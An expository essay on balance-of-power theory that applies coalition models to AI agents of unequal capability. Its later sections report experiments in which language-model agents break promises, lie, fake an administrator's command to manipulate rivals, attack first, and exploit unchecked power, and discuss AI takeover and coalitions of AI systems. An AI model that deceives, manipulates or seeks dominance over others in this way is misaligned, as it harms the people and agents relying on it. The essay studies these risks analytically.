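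The rule for sharing the winnings can matter as much as the partners' strength. At k = 8, C could expect 38 units from joining B on the original terms. If A offered C an equal split of everything, C could expect 50 units from joining A, so it would change sides. A would also gain, finishing with about 50 units instead of 45. B could then make C a better offer, which would return them to the bidding of the majority game. C might still stay with B if it did not believe A's promise.

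Jandoc (2016), in *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation*, studies this problem for groups in which the most powerful coalition wins a prize. Jandoc finds that some sharing rules make actors disagree about which coalition should form, and works out the conditions that rule out this disagreement. Under an equal split, for example, everybody wants as few partners as possible, while a proportional split gives actors a reason to prefer weak partners. Jandoc also finds that if an actor's power changes with its share of the prize, a coalition that was safe when it formed may later break up.

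### Leaving the work to others

States are especially tempted to wait when several of them could stop the leader. For example, a leader might have 40 units and six other states 10 each. Any five of the six can defeat the leader, but four can only match it. A state that joins loses the equivalent of two units, and each of the six loses all 10 of its units if nobody stops the leader.

If exactly five join, each of them is needed and none has a reason to leave. The sixth does best, because it is just as safe and gives up nothing, so all six would like to be the one that stays out. But no state should join alone, since it would give up two units without stopping the leader.

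When the states decide separately, each has to guess how likely it is that its joining will complete the coalition. Joining is worthwhile if that chance is at least one in five. The chance is exactly one in five for every state at two levels of willingness to join. At the higher level, each state joins about 95 percent of the time and the coalition succeeds 97 percent of the time. At the lower level, each joins about 54 percent of the time and the coalition succeeds 16 percent of the time. The six states hold 60 percent of all resources in both cases.

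In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) describe several ways this problem appears among states. A state far from the threat may leave the fighting to nearer states, which is often called buck-passing. A state next to an overwhelming rival may submit in the hope of milder treatment. When several states are rising, resisting one helps another. An ambitious state can make all this worse by offering some potential opponents a reward for staying out.

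Distance can also make neighbours more likely to balance. A neighbour has more reason to resist because it will probably be attacked early, and it can resist more easily because it fights on its own territory. Very weak states add so little to a coalition that they will usually hide or submit. States cannot hide in the threat game, where every state takes a side.

Shirkey and Savic (2017) treat balancing as a commitment problem and consider how uncertainty affects the choice between balancing and buck-passing. They also discuss hiding separately from bandwagoning. The distinction is important because bandwagoning adds to the leader's strength and hiding does not.

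### Siding with the strong

States may join a stronger side out of fear or because they expect to gain. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, emphasises gain. C's choice at k = 2 is of this kind, because A does not threaten C and C joins only for a share of B's resources.

If bandwagoning is common, a small defeat can have large effects, because each state that joins the winner gives the next one more reason to join. Schweller points out that the belief that bandwagoning is common lay behind the American policy of containment during the Cold War. If balancing is common, a large power can safely limit its commitments to the places that matter most to it, since other states will resist an aggressor on their own.

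Some states may balance against a rising state at one level of its power and bandwagon with it at another. *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (Fiammenghi, 2011) divides a state's rise into three stages. At first, more power makes the state safer, because it attracts allies and deters rivals. Past a certain point, its allies begin to leave and other states combine against it, so more power makes it less safe. If it grows strong enough that no coalition can defeat it, the others have to side with it, and it becomes safer again.

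In the simplest models, the last threshold is half of all resources. The earlier threshold, where coalitions begin to form, depends on what other states want and expect, and the majority limit does not determine it. An ambitious state between the two thresholds can either stop growing or try to reach the last one before other states act.

Fiammenghi also argues that counting how many states balance and how many bandwagon is a bad way to measure the result. A leader might have 40 units, its two rivals 27 and 25, and four small states two each. If the four small states join the leader, twice as many states bandwagon as balance, but the leader's side has only 48 units to its rivals' 52 and loses under the simple rule of conflict. Many small states sided with Napoleonic France, for example, but Austria, Britain and Russia still repeatedly endangered it.

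This correction is useful because the total strength on each side shows whether the leader is checked. The counts are still useful for showing how individual states behave.

### European great powers on land and at sea

In a 2005 paper on the European great powers since 1495, Levy and Thompson found that opposing coalitions became likely when the leading land power held about a third of the great powers' military capabilities. This suggests that European states were often willing to act well before any state approached half, while the others together still had about twice the leader's capabilities.

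The fact that coalitions form when the leader holds a third of resources does not establish that the limit itself is a third. A third is the largest share that opponents could match if they fought at only half of their combined strength, so poor coordination could explain why coalitions form at that point. But states might also act then to leave a margin for error, or because they expected the leader to keep growing.

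Military capabilities are also a narrower measure than the resources in the formal models. A country with a third of the soldiers might have much more or much less than a third of the wealth.

*Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010) compares coalitions in Europe with those in the global maritime system over the last five centuries. States often balanced against a leading power in Europe but did so much less at sea. When naval power became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller, and alliances with it became more frequent and larger.

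They attribute the difference to what the leading states wanted. Sea powers were more interested in access to markets than in taking territory from other great powers. This fits the geographical version of the theory, in which an island threatens its neighbours less, but is harder to reconcile with the basic model, in which every state wants all the resources it can safely take.

Levy and Thompson conclude that the lack of a coalition against the United States after the Cold War is no puzzle for balance-of-power theory, because the theory was never meant to apply to a global sea power. This is reasonable if the exception follows from the sea power's aims and reach. But if researchers choose the boundaries of the theory after seeing where balancing failed, no failure can count against it. Frendem (2016) also has separate theories for continental states and offshore balancers, so distance seems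 to be more than an excuse for this one case.

Ordeshook and colleagues test their theory on a much shorter period in their 1989 book, using the alliances of the European great powers from 1871 to 1914. These alliances are evidence about which partners states choose, but they provide little evidence about the majority limit, because no European great power held close to half of the total resources in those years. The sample is also small. It includes only about half a dozen great powers, and an alliance that lasted 20 years does not count as 20 independent tests of why states formed it.

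Such a test is still valuable because the theory predicts more than a general tendency to balance. It distinguishes balancers from central powers and specifies which attacks an alliance should rule out. Correct predictions about these details would support the theory more strongly than the observation that states with a common rival sometimes cooperate.

### State systems outside modern Europe

Most theories of the balance of power are based on European history, so the European record is a weak test of whether they apply elsewhere. Kaufman and colleagues therefore assembled eight studies of state systems that were premodern or outside Europe. The cases run from the Middle East under Assyria, beginning in 900 BC, to East Asia up to 1900, and include ancient India, China, Greece and Rome.

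The contributors look for balancing as a process as well as a balanced outcome. Kaufman and colleagues count an alliance as balancing only if its members aim to check a state that might dominate the whole system. An alliance with that state against a local rival counts as bandwagoning, even though it may look like balancing to the two neighbours. A state's efforts to build up its own power also count as balancing, including when it copies the leader's institutions or military methods.

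Their cases repeatedly end in hegemony. This is strong evidence against the claim that balance is the normal state of any system with several independent states. It may also help explain why scholars who know mainly European history reach a different conclusion.

It does not refute the majority limit, though. The limit is consistent with at least two ways a state could come to dominate. The state might grow past half of all resources while the others were still deciding what to do, after which even a coalition of all the others would fail. Or it might stay below half and defeat its opponents one at a time because they never combined. To tell these cases apart, a historian would need to know each state's share of resources at the time, which would be very difficult to establish for the ancient systems.

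Hegemony in these studies also differs from elimination. Kaufman and colleagues define it as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy, and treat it as a matter of degree. A subordinate kingdom can survive under a hegemon for centuries with its own ruler. It is not clear whether this counts as survival in Niou and Ordeshook's models, where a state either keeps its sovereignty or loses it.

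Newcomers can restore a balance that the original members could not. If one state has 55 of 100 units and a newcomer brings another 20, the leader's share falls from 55 to 46 percent. Kaufman and colleagues cite the argument that newcomers helped preserve Europe's balance, the most important being Russia and the United States. If that is right, Europe's record partly reflects the entry of new states, and is weaker evidence of what a closed group of states would have done.

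*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a Duck of Minerva post about a review of four books on the subject, concludes that the evidence rules out the stronger versions of the theory. It allows that a weaker version might hold, but only by separating the mechanisms that produce balancing from predictions about the whole system. Under that version, states may often try to balance against power without the system reaching a balance.

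Measurements of balancing depend partly on how the term is defined. After 2000, some scholars described limited diplomatic resistance to the United States as "soft balancing". Critics whom Kaufman and colleagues cite reply that this is no different from ordinary diplomatic friction. The objection seems right for tests of the majority limit, since a diplomatic protest adds no strength to a coalition.

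### Who joins a war already under way

Ruggiero conducted the largest statistical study of the decision to join a conflict. It covers 2,436 international disputes between 1816 and 2014, from quarrels over fishing to world wars. Most involved only two countries and killed nobody, so there are few large wars to learn from directly. Ruggiero deals with this by estimating the preferences that would best explain decisions both to attack and to join.

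In the model, one country may attack a rival, and the others then decide simultaneously whether to fight. Countries on the attacker's side become more likely to join as their side's advantage grows, and countries on the target's side become less likely to. When the balance of power is even, the fitted chance of joining is about 19 percent for the attacker's side and 6 percent for the target's.

Ruggiero calls this pattern bandwagoning, but each country's alignment in the model is fixed before the war, so it can only fight for that side or stay out. A country that aids an ally because the ally is likely to win therefore counts as bandwagoning, although it has not gone over to a threatening power. This is narrower than the behaviour Schweller described, and the model does not measure how often a potential victim joins the aggressor.

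The low figure for the target's side also depends on how Ruggiero classifies countries that did not fight. Such a country goes on the attacker's side only if it was the attacker's ally or the target's rival. All other bystanders go on the target's side. Many of them may have had little interest in saving the target, so the gap between 19 and 6 percent is not a simple comparison of equally committed allies.

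Power is measured as the ability of each side's members to change the outcome, taking into account how likely other countries are to join. This makes sense because an army that never fights has little effect, but it also means that the measure partly depends on the willingness to join that it is supposed to explain. The relation is also weak, with the power balance accounting for only about 5 percent of the variation on the attacker's side and 2 percent on the target's.

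Ruggiero does not conclude that countries would never balance. Countries avoid starting wars in which they expect strong opposition, so those wars are missing from the data. The same effect appears in the three-state example, where A attacked only when C would not defend B. If fear of a coalition deterred every dangerous attack, the coalitions that mattered most would never fight.

Ruggiero's direct comparison of inequality in countries' military capabilities with the number of countries that fought shows no discernible pattern. The positive relation appears only with the model's own measures of power and expected war size. Whether these measures improve on the raw data depends on how far one believes the model.

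The estimates also help to explain when a country does better by waiting. Between 1816 and 1869, a country whose side won without its help received about 79 percent of the direct benefit it would have had by fighting, compared with about 5 percent after 1989. Free riding on a victory should therefore have been much more attractive in the earlier period. But after 1989 the estimated loss from defeat was about 15 times the average value of winning, so a country still had a strong reason to stay out even though it would receive little of the benefit if its side won.

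Economic ties made more than 94 percent of countries less likely to join a war in every period, but until 1989 they made most countries more willing to start one. Ruggiero explains that the target's side often has more countries, so when all countries become less willing to join, the attacker usually faces less opposition.

All these results concern states' willingness to join a war. The study does not test whether the states outside a war would have been strong enough to stop the attacker if they had all joined. Such tests are scarce partly because the theory is difficult. Ruggiero notes that researchers moved away from the models of Wagner and of Niou and Ordeshook because they found it hard to identify clear mechanisms in games with many players.

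### Tests with human players

An experimenter can set each player's strength exactly and observe coalitions that are rare in history. In the coalition game that Jandoc tested, players learned to think further ahead with practice.

This evidence shows whether people choose the coalition partners that the theory says they should, given the rule that the stronger coalition wins. It does not test whether half is the limit, because that rule is part of the game. The players could not have discovered that some other share was enough.

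Van Belle's simulation comes closer to testing the guarantee of survival. Seven players competed over the Internet in a simplified world of self-interested states, and many runs provided enough data for statistical analysis. Van Belle tested five hypotheses based on the formal models by recording how power was distributed and how many players remained at the end.

The simulation was deliberately more complicated and less certain than those models. If a distribution that should be safe often led to eliminations, either the players failed to find the right strategies or the added complications changed which strategies were right.

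Tests of single factors gave clear statistical results, but analyzing several factors together produced what Van Belle calls "a modest surprise". It is therefore risky to treat the simulation as a simple confirmation of the formal theory. Each elimination leaves fewer players and usually makes someone stronger, so an apparent effect of the number of players may partly come from the distribution of power, or the reverse.

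Players may also care less about survival than the states in the threat game do. Someone eliminated from an Internet simulation loses only a game, so they can reasonably accept a gamble that a government would refuse. A player might therefore be eliminated because they wanted to win badly enough to risk losing, even if a safe counteroffer was available.

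## What the limit implies for AI agents of unequal capability

Van Belle's simulation used human players, but researchers have since put AI agents in similar games of attack, alliance and betrayal. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model, usually a large language model of the kind behind chatbots, to pursue a goal through a series of actions. Agents differ widely in capability, and some writers hope that the weaker ones could together restrain the strongest. The majority limit gives a simple condition for this, but theorists derived it for states, so applying it to AI agents is an inference from models of states. The experiments so far provide evidence about the assumptions of those models rather than about the limit itself.

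### Five agents and a fast-growing leader

Suppose five AI agents, A to E, hold 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 units of a single resource. The other four can stop A together, since they hold 60 units, but E is still in danger. A can form a majority with B, C or D, and B, C and D can form one without A. Adding E never turns a minority into a majority, so E is what Niou and Ordeshook call inessential. E can't save itself by giving resources to A either, because A needs ten more units to reach half and E has only eight.

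Now suppose that A's resources double every four months and everyone else's double every six. After t months, A has 40 × 2<sup>t/4</sup> units and the others have 60 × 2<sup>t/6</sup>. A overtakes them when 2<sup>t/12</sup> reaches 1.5, after about seven months.

| Month | A's share | Share of the other four | E's share | Is E essential? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% | 60% | 8.0% | no |
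| 2 | 43% | 57% | 7.6% | yes |
| 4 | 46% | 54% | 7.2% | yes |
| 6 | 49% | 51% | 6.9% | yes |
| 8 | 51% | 49% | 6.5% | no |

After about seven weeks, A and E together hold more than half of the resources, so E becomes essential even though its share is shrinking. It stays essential for a little over five months, until A alone passes half. All the others then lose their protection at once, even though each has more than doubled its resources.

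The seven-month figure depends on the gap between the growth rates. If A doubled every five months instead of four, it would need about 17 months to pass half, and if everyone grew at the same rate, it never would. The others may also have less time than the table suggests. If poor coordination reduced their combined strength by a fifth, A would be stronger than all of them together after about three months. Like states facing a rising power, they might have to act while A still looked harmless.

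### What makes an agent strong

The example assumes that one number measures each agent's strength. For AI agents, that number might measure computing power, money, access to other systems or skill, and an agent could lead in one and trail in another. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) treats unequal access to agents, differences in their quality and differences in their number as separate sources of power. If one owner has a thousand mediocre agents and another has a single excellent one, there is no obvious way to compare their power. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) gives each agent a profile of abilities in mathematics, factual knowledge and logic instead of a single score.

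Even within one game, the ranking of agents can change with the length of play. *So Long Sucker* describes 162 games played by four AI models in January 2026, under rules that eventually force a player to betray its allies to win. In short games of about 17 turns, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B won 67 percent of the time and Google's Gemini 3 Flash won 9 percent. In games of about 54 turns, GPT-OSS won 10 percent and Gemini 90 percent. It would be hard to say which of the two a coalition should have opposed.

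Computing power is easier to measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of how much of it five leading AI developers were using at the end of 2025, in units equivalent to one Nvidia H100 chip. The shares in the last column are calculated from these estimates.

| Developer | Estimated use (H100 equivalents) | Share of the five-developer total |
| --- | --- | --- |
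| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10% |

If these five were the whole system, none would be close to half. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would be the only pair that could form a majority. All five would be essential, including SpaceXAI, which could complete a majority with OpenAI and Anthropic, for example. The estimates are uncertain, but the conclusion that none would reach half is fairly safe. Even if one developer were at the top of its 90 percent range and the other four at the bottom of theirs, that developer would have at most 44 percent.

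Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI, though, so each of these five developers has a smaller share of the world total. The five are also companies run by people, and they use much of their computing power to serve customers. About half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to running its products.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years. It therefore doubled roughly every six months, the same rate as the four slower agents in the example. A leader that doubled every four months would be growing faster than OpenAI did, but its advantage would still depend on how fast its rivals grew.

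### Rented chips and copied skills

States in the threat game own their resources until they give them away or another state takes them, but AI developers often rent theirs. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. SpaceX has begun renting capacity to Anthropic and Google.

Ownership is much more concentrated than use. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google holds around a quarter of all the computing power sold since 2022, by the count in Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

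An agent that rents resources to another can weaken it without fighting, by taking them back. If A has 40 units and B has 25, but A rents 15 of its units from B, then B could take those back and have 40 units to A's 25. A's apparent lead would depend on B's consent or on a court that made B honour the lease, so enforceable agreements would protect the strongest agent in this case.

Skill also differs from territory in that one agent can gain it without another losing it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can easily copy AI software, which spreads the huge cost of training over millions of copies. If skill counts as a resource, the total amount of resources in the models is no longer fixed.

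Suppose all the units in the example are skills that agents can copy, and that copied skills add up. If A stole a copy of everything B could do, A would have 65 units and the others would still have 60. A would be predominant, with 52 percent of the units, but B would have lost nothing. If B instead gave C a copy of ten units, A's share would fall from 40 to 36 percent. Weaker agents could therefore catch up by sharing skills, without losing any themselves.

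A gift to the leader would also work differently. A needs 10 units to reach half if another agent has to give them up, but 20 if it receives copies, because the other agents keep what they have. Real skills do not add up this neatly, since a copy of a skill the recipient already has adds little. A copied agent also needs chips to run on, and two agents cannot use the same capacity at the same time. Where chips are scarce, the fixed-total models may still be a reasonable guide.

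### Whether weaker agents add up to a strong one

Some kinds of strength do add up. In a distributed denial-of-service attack, many weak machines together send enough traffic to overwhelm a well-equipped target. Hammond and colleagues expect AI agents to make such attacks more potent by adapting and looking for new weaknesses together. Agents with different abilities can also do things that none could do alone. For example, one might lack safeguards while another has access to a system or specialises in a needed task. Such a coalition could be stronger than the sum of its members, and could then check a leader with somewhat more than half of the resources.

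Other kinds of strength cannot be summed across agents. If one agent cannot find a flaw in a piece of software, a hundred copies of that agent may all miss it too. Copies also share weaknesses, so a leader that learns how to disable one might be able to disable them all.

An experiment in Diplomacy, a board game of alliances among seven European powers, suggests how one agent could talk others out of opposing it. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) set up a position in which six powers, all run by the model Mistral-Small, considered Turkey an enemy. Turkey then had one round of messages to improve relations. When it faked an administrator's command that the others supposedly had to obey, 31 percent of attempts moved a power away from treating it as an enemy. Lies succeeded 11 percent of the time. Another model might be harder to fool, but all six members of a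 coalition of Mistral-Small agents would have shared the same vulnerability.

The models also assume that every actor takes a side. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* puts each agent in exactly one coalition, on the grounds that limits on computing power and memory prevent an agent from contributing to several during the same task. That assumption is plausible for a busy agent, but the owner of many agents could send some to each side or keep most of them out.

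### When several agents count as one

A state in these models is one actor with one set of interests. Thousands of AI agents may run the same model or serve the same owner, and in the five-agent example the answer depends heavily on who counts as separate:

- If A and D have the same owner and act together, they have 52 units and can defeat everyone else without growing at all.
- If D and E join permanently, they have 20 units. Every remaining actor is then essential, so E is safer as part of a larger actor than it was alone.
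- If A is really four agents of ten units each with conflicting goals, B becomes the largest actor with 25.

Common ownership seems a better reason to treat agents as one actor than a common model does. Some decision theorists, however, think that agents who know they are alike should cooperate even in a single encounter, because each can reason that the other will probably make the same choice. Hammond and colleagues discuss this possibility for agents built on the same AI system.

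The evidence is mixed on whether copies of the same model cooperate with each other. In *NomicLaw* (2025), language-model agents proposed rules and voted on them. The density of endorsements between agents was 0.25 when they all used the same model and 0.11 when they used different ones. But *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) matched copies of a model against each other in a game, and 96 percent of GPT-5's games ended in an attack.

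Instructions can also set similar agents against each other. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes a simulation in which an agent instructed to look after its own survival and reproduction judged another agent with the same instructions to be its most dangerous competitor and attacked it first. A coalition of agents with moral instructions later eliminated the attacker. It resembles the checking coalition of balance-of-power theory, which has difficulty explaining why selfish members would cooperate, but these agents did not need a selfish reason to do so.

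Groups of agents might also come to behave like a single actor without anyone intending it. Hammond and colleagues call this idea speculative and know of no example among advanced AI agents.

### Promises that agents might be able to check

An AI agent could in principle read another agent's code before trusting it, or run a copy to see what it would do, whereas people cannot read each other's minds. An agent could also promise to delete secret information and then actually forget it. Hammond and colleagues report that mutual inspection of code can help agents reach better outcomes in theory but "has yet to find practical applications". Another problem is that an agent's owner could show others one version of the agent and run a different one.

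Binding commitments could endanger weak agents as well as protect them, just as they could with members of a junta. Hammond and colleagues add that the ability to commit makes threats and extortion more credible. They also worry that nobody could cancel a commitment made by mistake, and that agents might rush to commit before their rivals do.

Current language models often break promises when they can. Duffy and colleagues tracked four models over eight games of Diplomacy each, using another AI model to identify promises and judge whether the player kept them. Overall, the models broke 35 to 51 percent of their promises. They broke 66 to 76 percent of promises to support another player's units, but 19 to 49 percent of promises not to attack. A checking coalition relies especially on promises of support.

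Some of these failures were probably mistakes. The game rejected between 6 and 14 percent of models' orders as invalid in the main trials, and the judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise. Agreement between judges was only moderate on a sample of 50 messages.

In the five-agent example, even fairly reliable partners might not be enough. The others can beat A's 40 units only if B and at least two of C, D and E fight. If each of the four independently fights nine times in ten, they beat A 87 percent of the time. This falls to 55 percent if each fights seven times in ten, and to 25 percent at five in ten. Their combined 60 units would be enough, but that is only eight more than B, C and D have together, so the coalition has little to spare.

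### Attack and restraint in experiments

In Chupilkin's game, agents of equal strength choose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. The outcomes for an agent, from best to worst, are attacking while the others do nothing, peace, a mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Chupilkin ran 80 games of each version, divided equally among GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

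| Version | Games ending in war |
| --- | --- |
| Two agents, unknown number of periods | 65% |
| Three agents, unknown number of periods | 81% |
| Two agents who can exchange public messages | 43% |
| Two agents who know there are ten periods | 100% |

Wagner's result concerns survival, so the higher rate of war among three agents does not contradict it. Part of the increase may come from having one more agent that could attack. If every agent attacked independently with the same probability in both cases, and two agents went to war 65 percent of the time, three agents would do so 79 percent of the time. Sonnet's results need another explanation, since it never attacked in the two-agent baseline but 30 percent of its three-agent games ended in war.

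Messages made war less common, even though agents could break their promises. GPT-5 sometimes proposed rules, such as announcing an attack one round in advance. But the game gives agents no way to defend a victim or divide its resources, so they could not form a coalition to check an attacker. Most wars also started in the first period, before agents had seen how the others behaved.

Borah (2026) studied unequal power more directly in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*. Four agents running the same model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round they take money out, and what remains doubles, up to a maximum of $120. The pool collapses if less than $12 is left. Each agent earns a third of what it takes and a quarter of what everyone leaves.

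When the agents are equal, each can take up to $30 at a time. In one unequal version, a "boss" has the same limit but chooses after seeing what the others took. In another, a "king" also moves last and can take everything that is left. In a third, the king can also lie about the size of the pool. Borah ran each version five times with each of eleven models and counted how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds. Compared with the rate for equal agents, the survival rate was 35 percent lower with a boss, 73 percent lower with a king and 87 percent lower with a king who could lie.

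With GPT-5, the pool lasted in all five runs with a boss and in none with a king. With GPT-4o, it lasted in all five runs with a king; in one of them, the king took little until the last round. With GPT-4o-mini, the king took nearly everything and the pool collapsed in the first round.

Even if the king was a predominant actor that nobody could stop, it had a selfish reason to make the pool last. It would earn $40 by taking all $120 in the first round, but $360 if everyone left the pool alone for 12 rounds. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions of a separate test, yet it destroyed the pool when it played. The models of states assume that actors understand their interests and follow them, and these agents often did not. This is a serious problem for any guarantee of survival that depends on an attacker calculating what will happen next.

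Borah's weaker agents could not communicate, punish the king or form a coalition, so the experiment shows how agents used unchecked power but did not test whether the weaker agents could have checked it. It also did not mix models of different capability in one group.

Other simulations allow attacks as well as sharing. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), populations of up to 60 agents competed for energy over 1,000 steps. Their strategies differed between models, so it would be premature to generalize about how AI agents divide resources.

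### Diplomacy and its half mark

Diplomacy comes closer to the threat game, because players can gain territory and negotiate with each other. According to *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), each player starts with three or four of the board's 34 supply centres and needs 18 to win outright, so the game also has a limit near half.

Duffy and colleagues usually had the model under study play France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small model. Stronger models tended to score higher. In another trial, Devstral-Small played France itself, with its instructions rewritten to demand constant attacks. It won nine games out of ten, compared with three under the original instructions. Its rivals together began with more than four times as many centres, so they had the strength to stop it but usually failed.

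In this example, a coalition could have formed but did not. The players were weak, though, and Duffy and colleagues note that these models often left units idle when they should have moved. Better players might notice a growing leader earlier, but they would also be better at dividing their opponents.

Relations generally got worse as a player gained supply centres. Duffy and colleagues say that growing players came to see everyone else as an enemy, so the pattern may show the leader turning on its rivals rather than the rivals balancing against the leader. OpenAI's o3 kept good relations despite building a large army. Without negotiation, it scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2, but with negotiation the difference was only 0.65 and could easily have been chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its friends. If so, alliances restrained a strong player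 without the others having to defeat it.

### Bargaining between strong and weak agents

In the threat game, a small actor survives by making the right offer, so an agent that bargains badly could be eliminated even if it is essential. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had agents negotiate purchases, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two versions of Qwen2.5 as the weak ones. Weak buyers paid about 2 percent more than strong buyers.

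That is a small loss, but the comparison covers only 39 cases in which every pairing of models reached a deal. It leaves out negotiations in which a weak agent failed to reach one, and in the threat game failure would mean elimination. Instructions can also affect these results. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cautions that because its buyers and sellers had different prompts, their shares of the gains do not measure an intrinsic bargaining bias.

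*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) concludes from early evidence that poorly equipped agents lose predictably. It discusses two proposed remedies: giving everyone a basic level of service, and using credentials so that agents deal only with others of similar capability. In a balance-of-power setting, the second remedy would keep stronger agents from exploiting a weaker one, but it would also prevent the weaker agent from seeking their protection.

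### Arguments over relying on a balance

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on whether one AI system will end up controlling everything, makes the most direct case for a balance. It argues that an AI system with a small lead could defeat any one rival but not several at once, so the others would combine to contain it. Its evidence comes from multiplayer strategy games, where players usually gang up on a leader. The essay acknowledges that some players are eliminated early, which matches E's position in the five-agent example.

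According to the essay, this would fail only if the leader's capability doubled in much less time than its rivals needed to catch up, and each improvement made the next one possible without strongly diminishing returns. The leader would also benefit if attack were easier than defence, especially in cyber conflict. The author thinks these conditions are unlikely to all hold at once, partly because training a successor model seems to take three to six months.

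The majority limit makes the condition on timing more precise. If all the systems grow at the same rate but the leader started earlier, it has 2<sup>L/T</sup> times the resources of each rival, where L is its lead and T is the doubling time. To outweigh four equal rivals combined, it needs more than four times the resources of each, so its lead must be longer than two doubling times, or more than a year if the doubling time is six months. A leader that also grows faster needs a shorter head start.

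A balance might be dangerous even while it lasts. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that AI advances could upset the balance of power between states and make war between great powers more likely. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* favours a world with many powerful systems, but argues that rivals who expected one project to take over might attack it before it did. Both concerns resemble the problem of preventive war near the majority limit. A coalition of AI systems strong enough to stop a leader could do a great deal of damage in the process.

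*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* raises the further objection that competition could gradually favour AI systems that spend nothing on helping people. The formal models also suggest that if AI systems came to hold nearly all the resources, people could be inessential, like E, and a stable balance among the systems would not protect people unless some systems cared about them.

Weaker states face a similar problem if the United States or China gains a decisive lead in AI. Forethought proposes that these "middle powers" keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI is advancing quickly, and use it to ensure that any superintelligence refuses to help the leading state disempower them. In the models' terms, they would be asking for a commitment while they were still needed. Such a refusal might be more credible than a government's promise, but only if the weaker states could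 inspect the system and the leader could not retrain it later.
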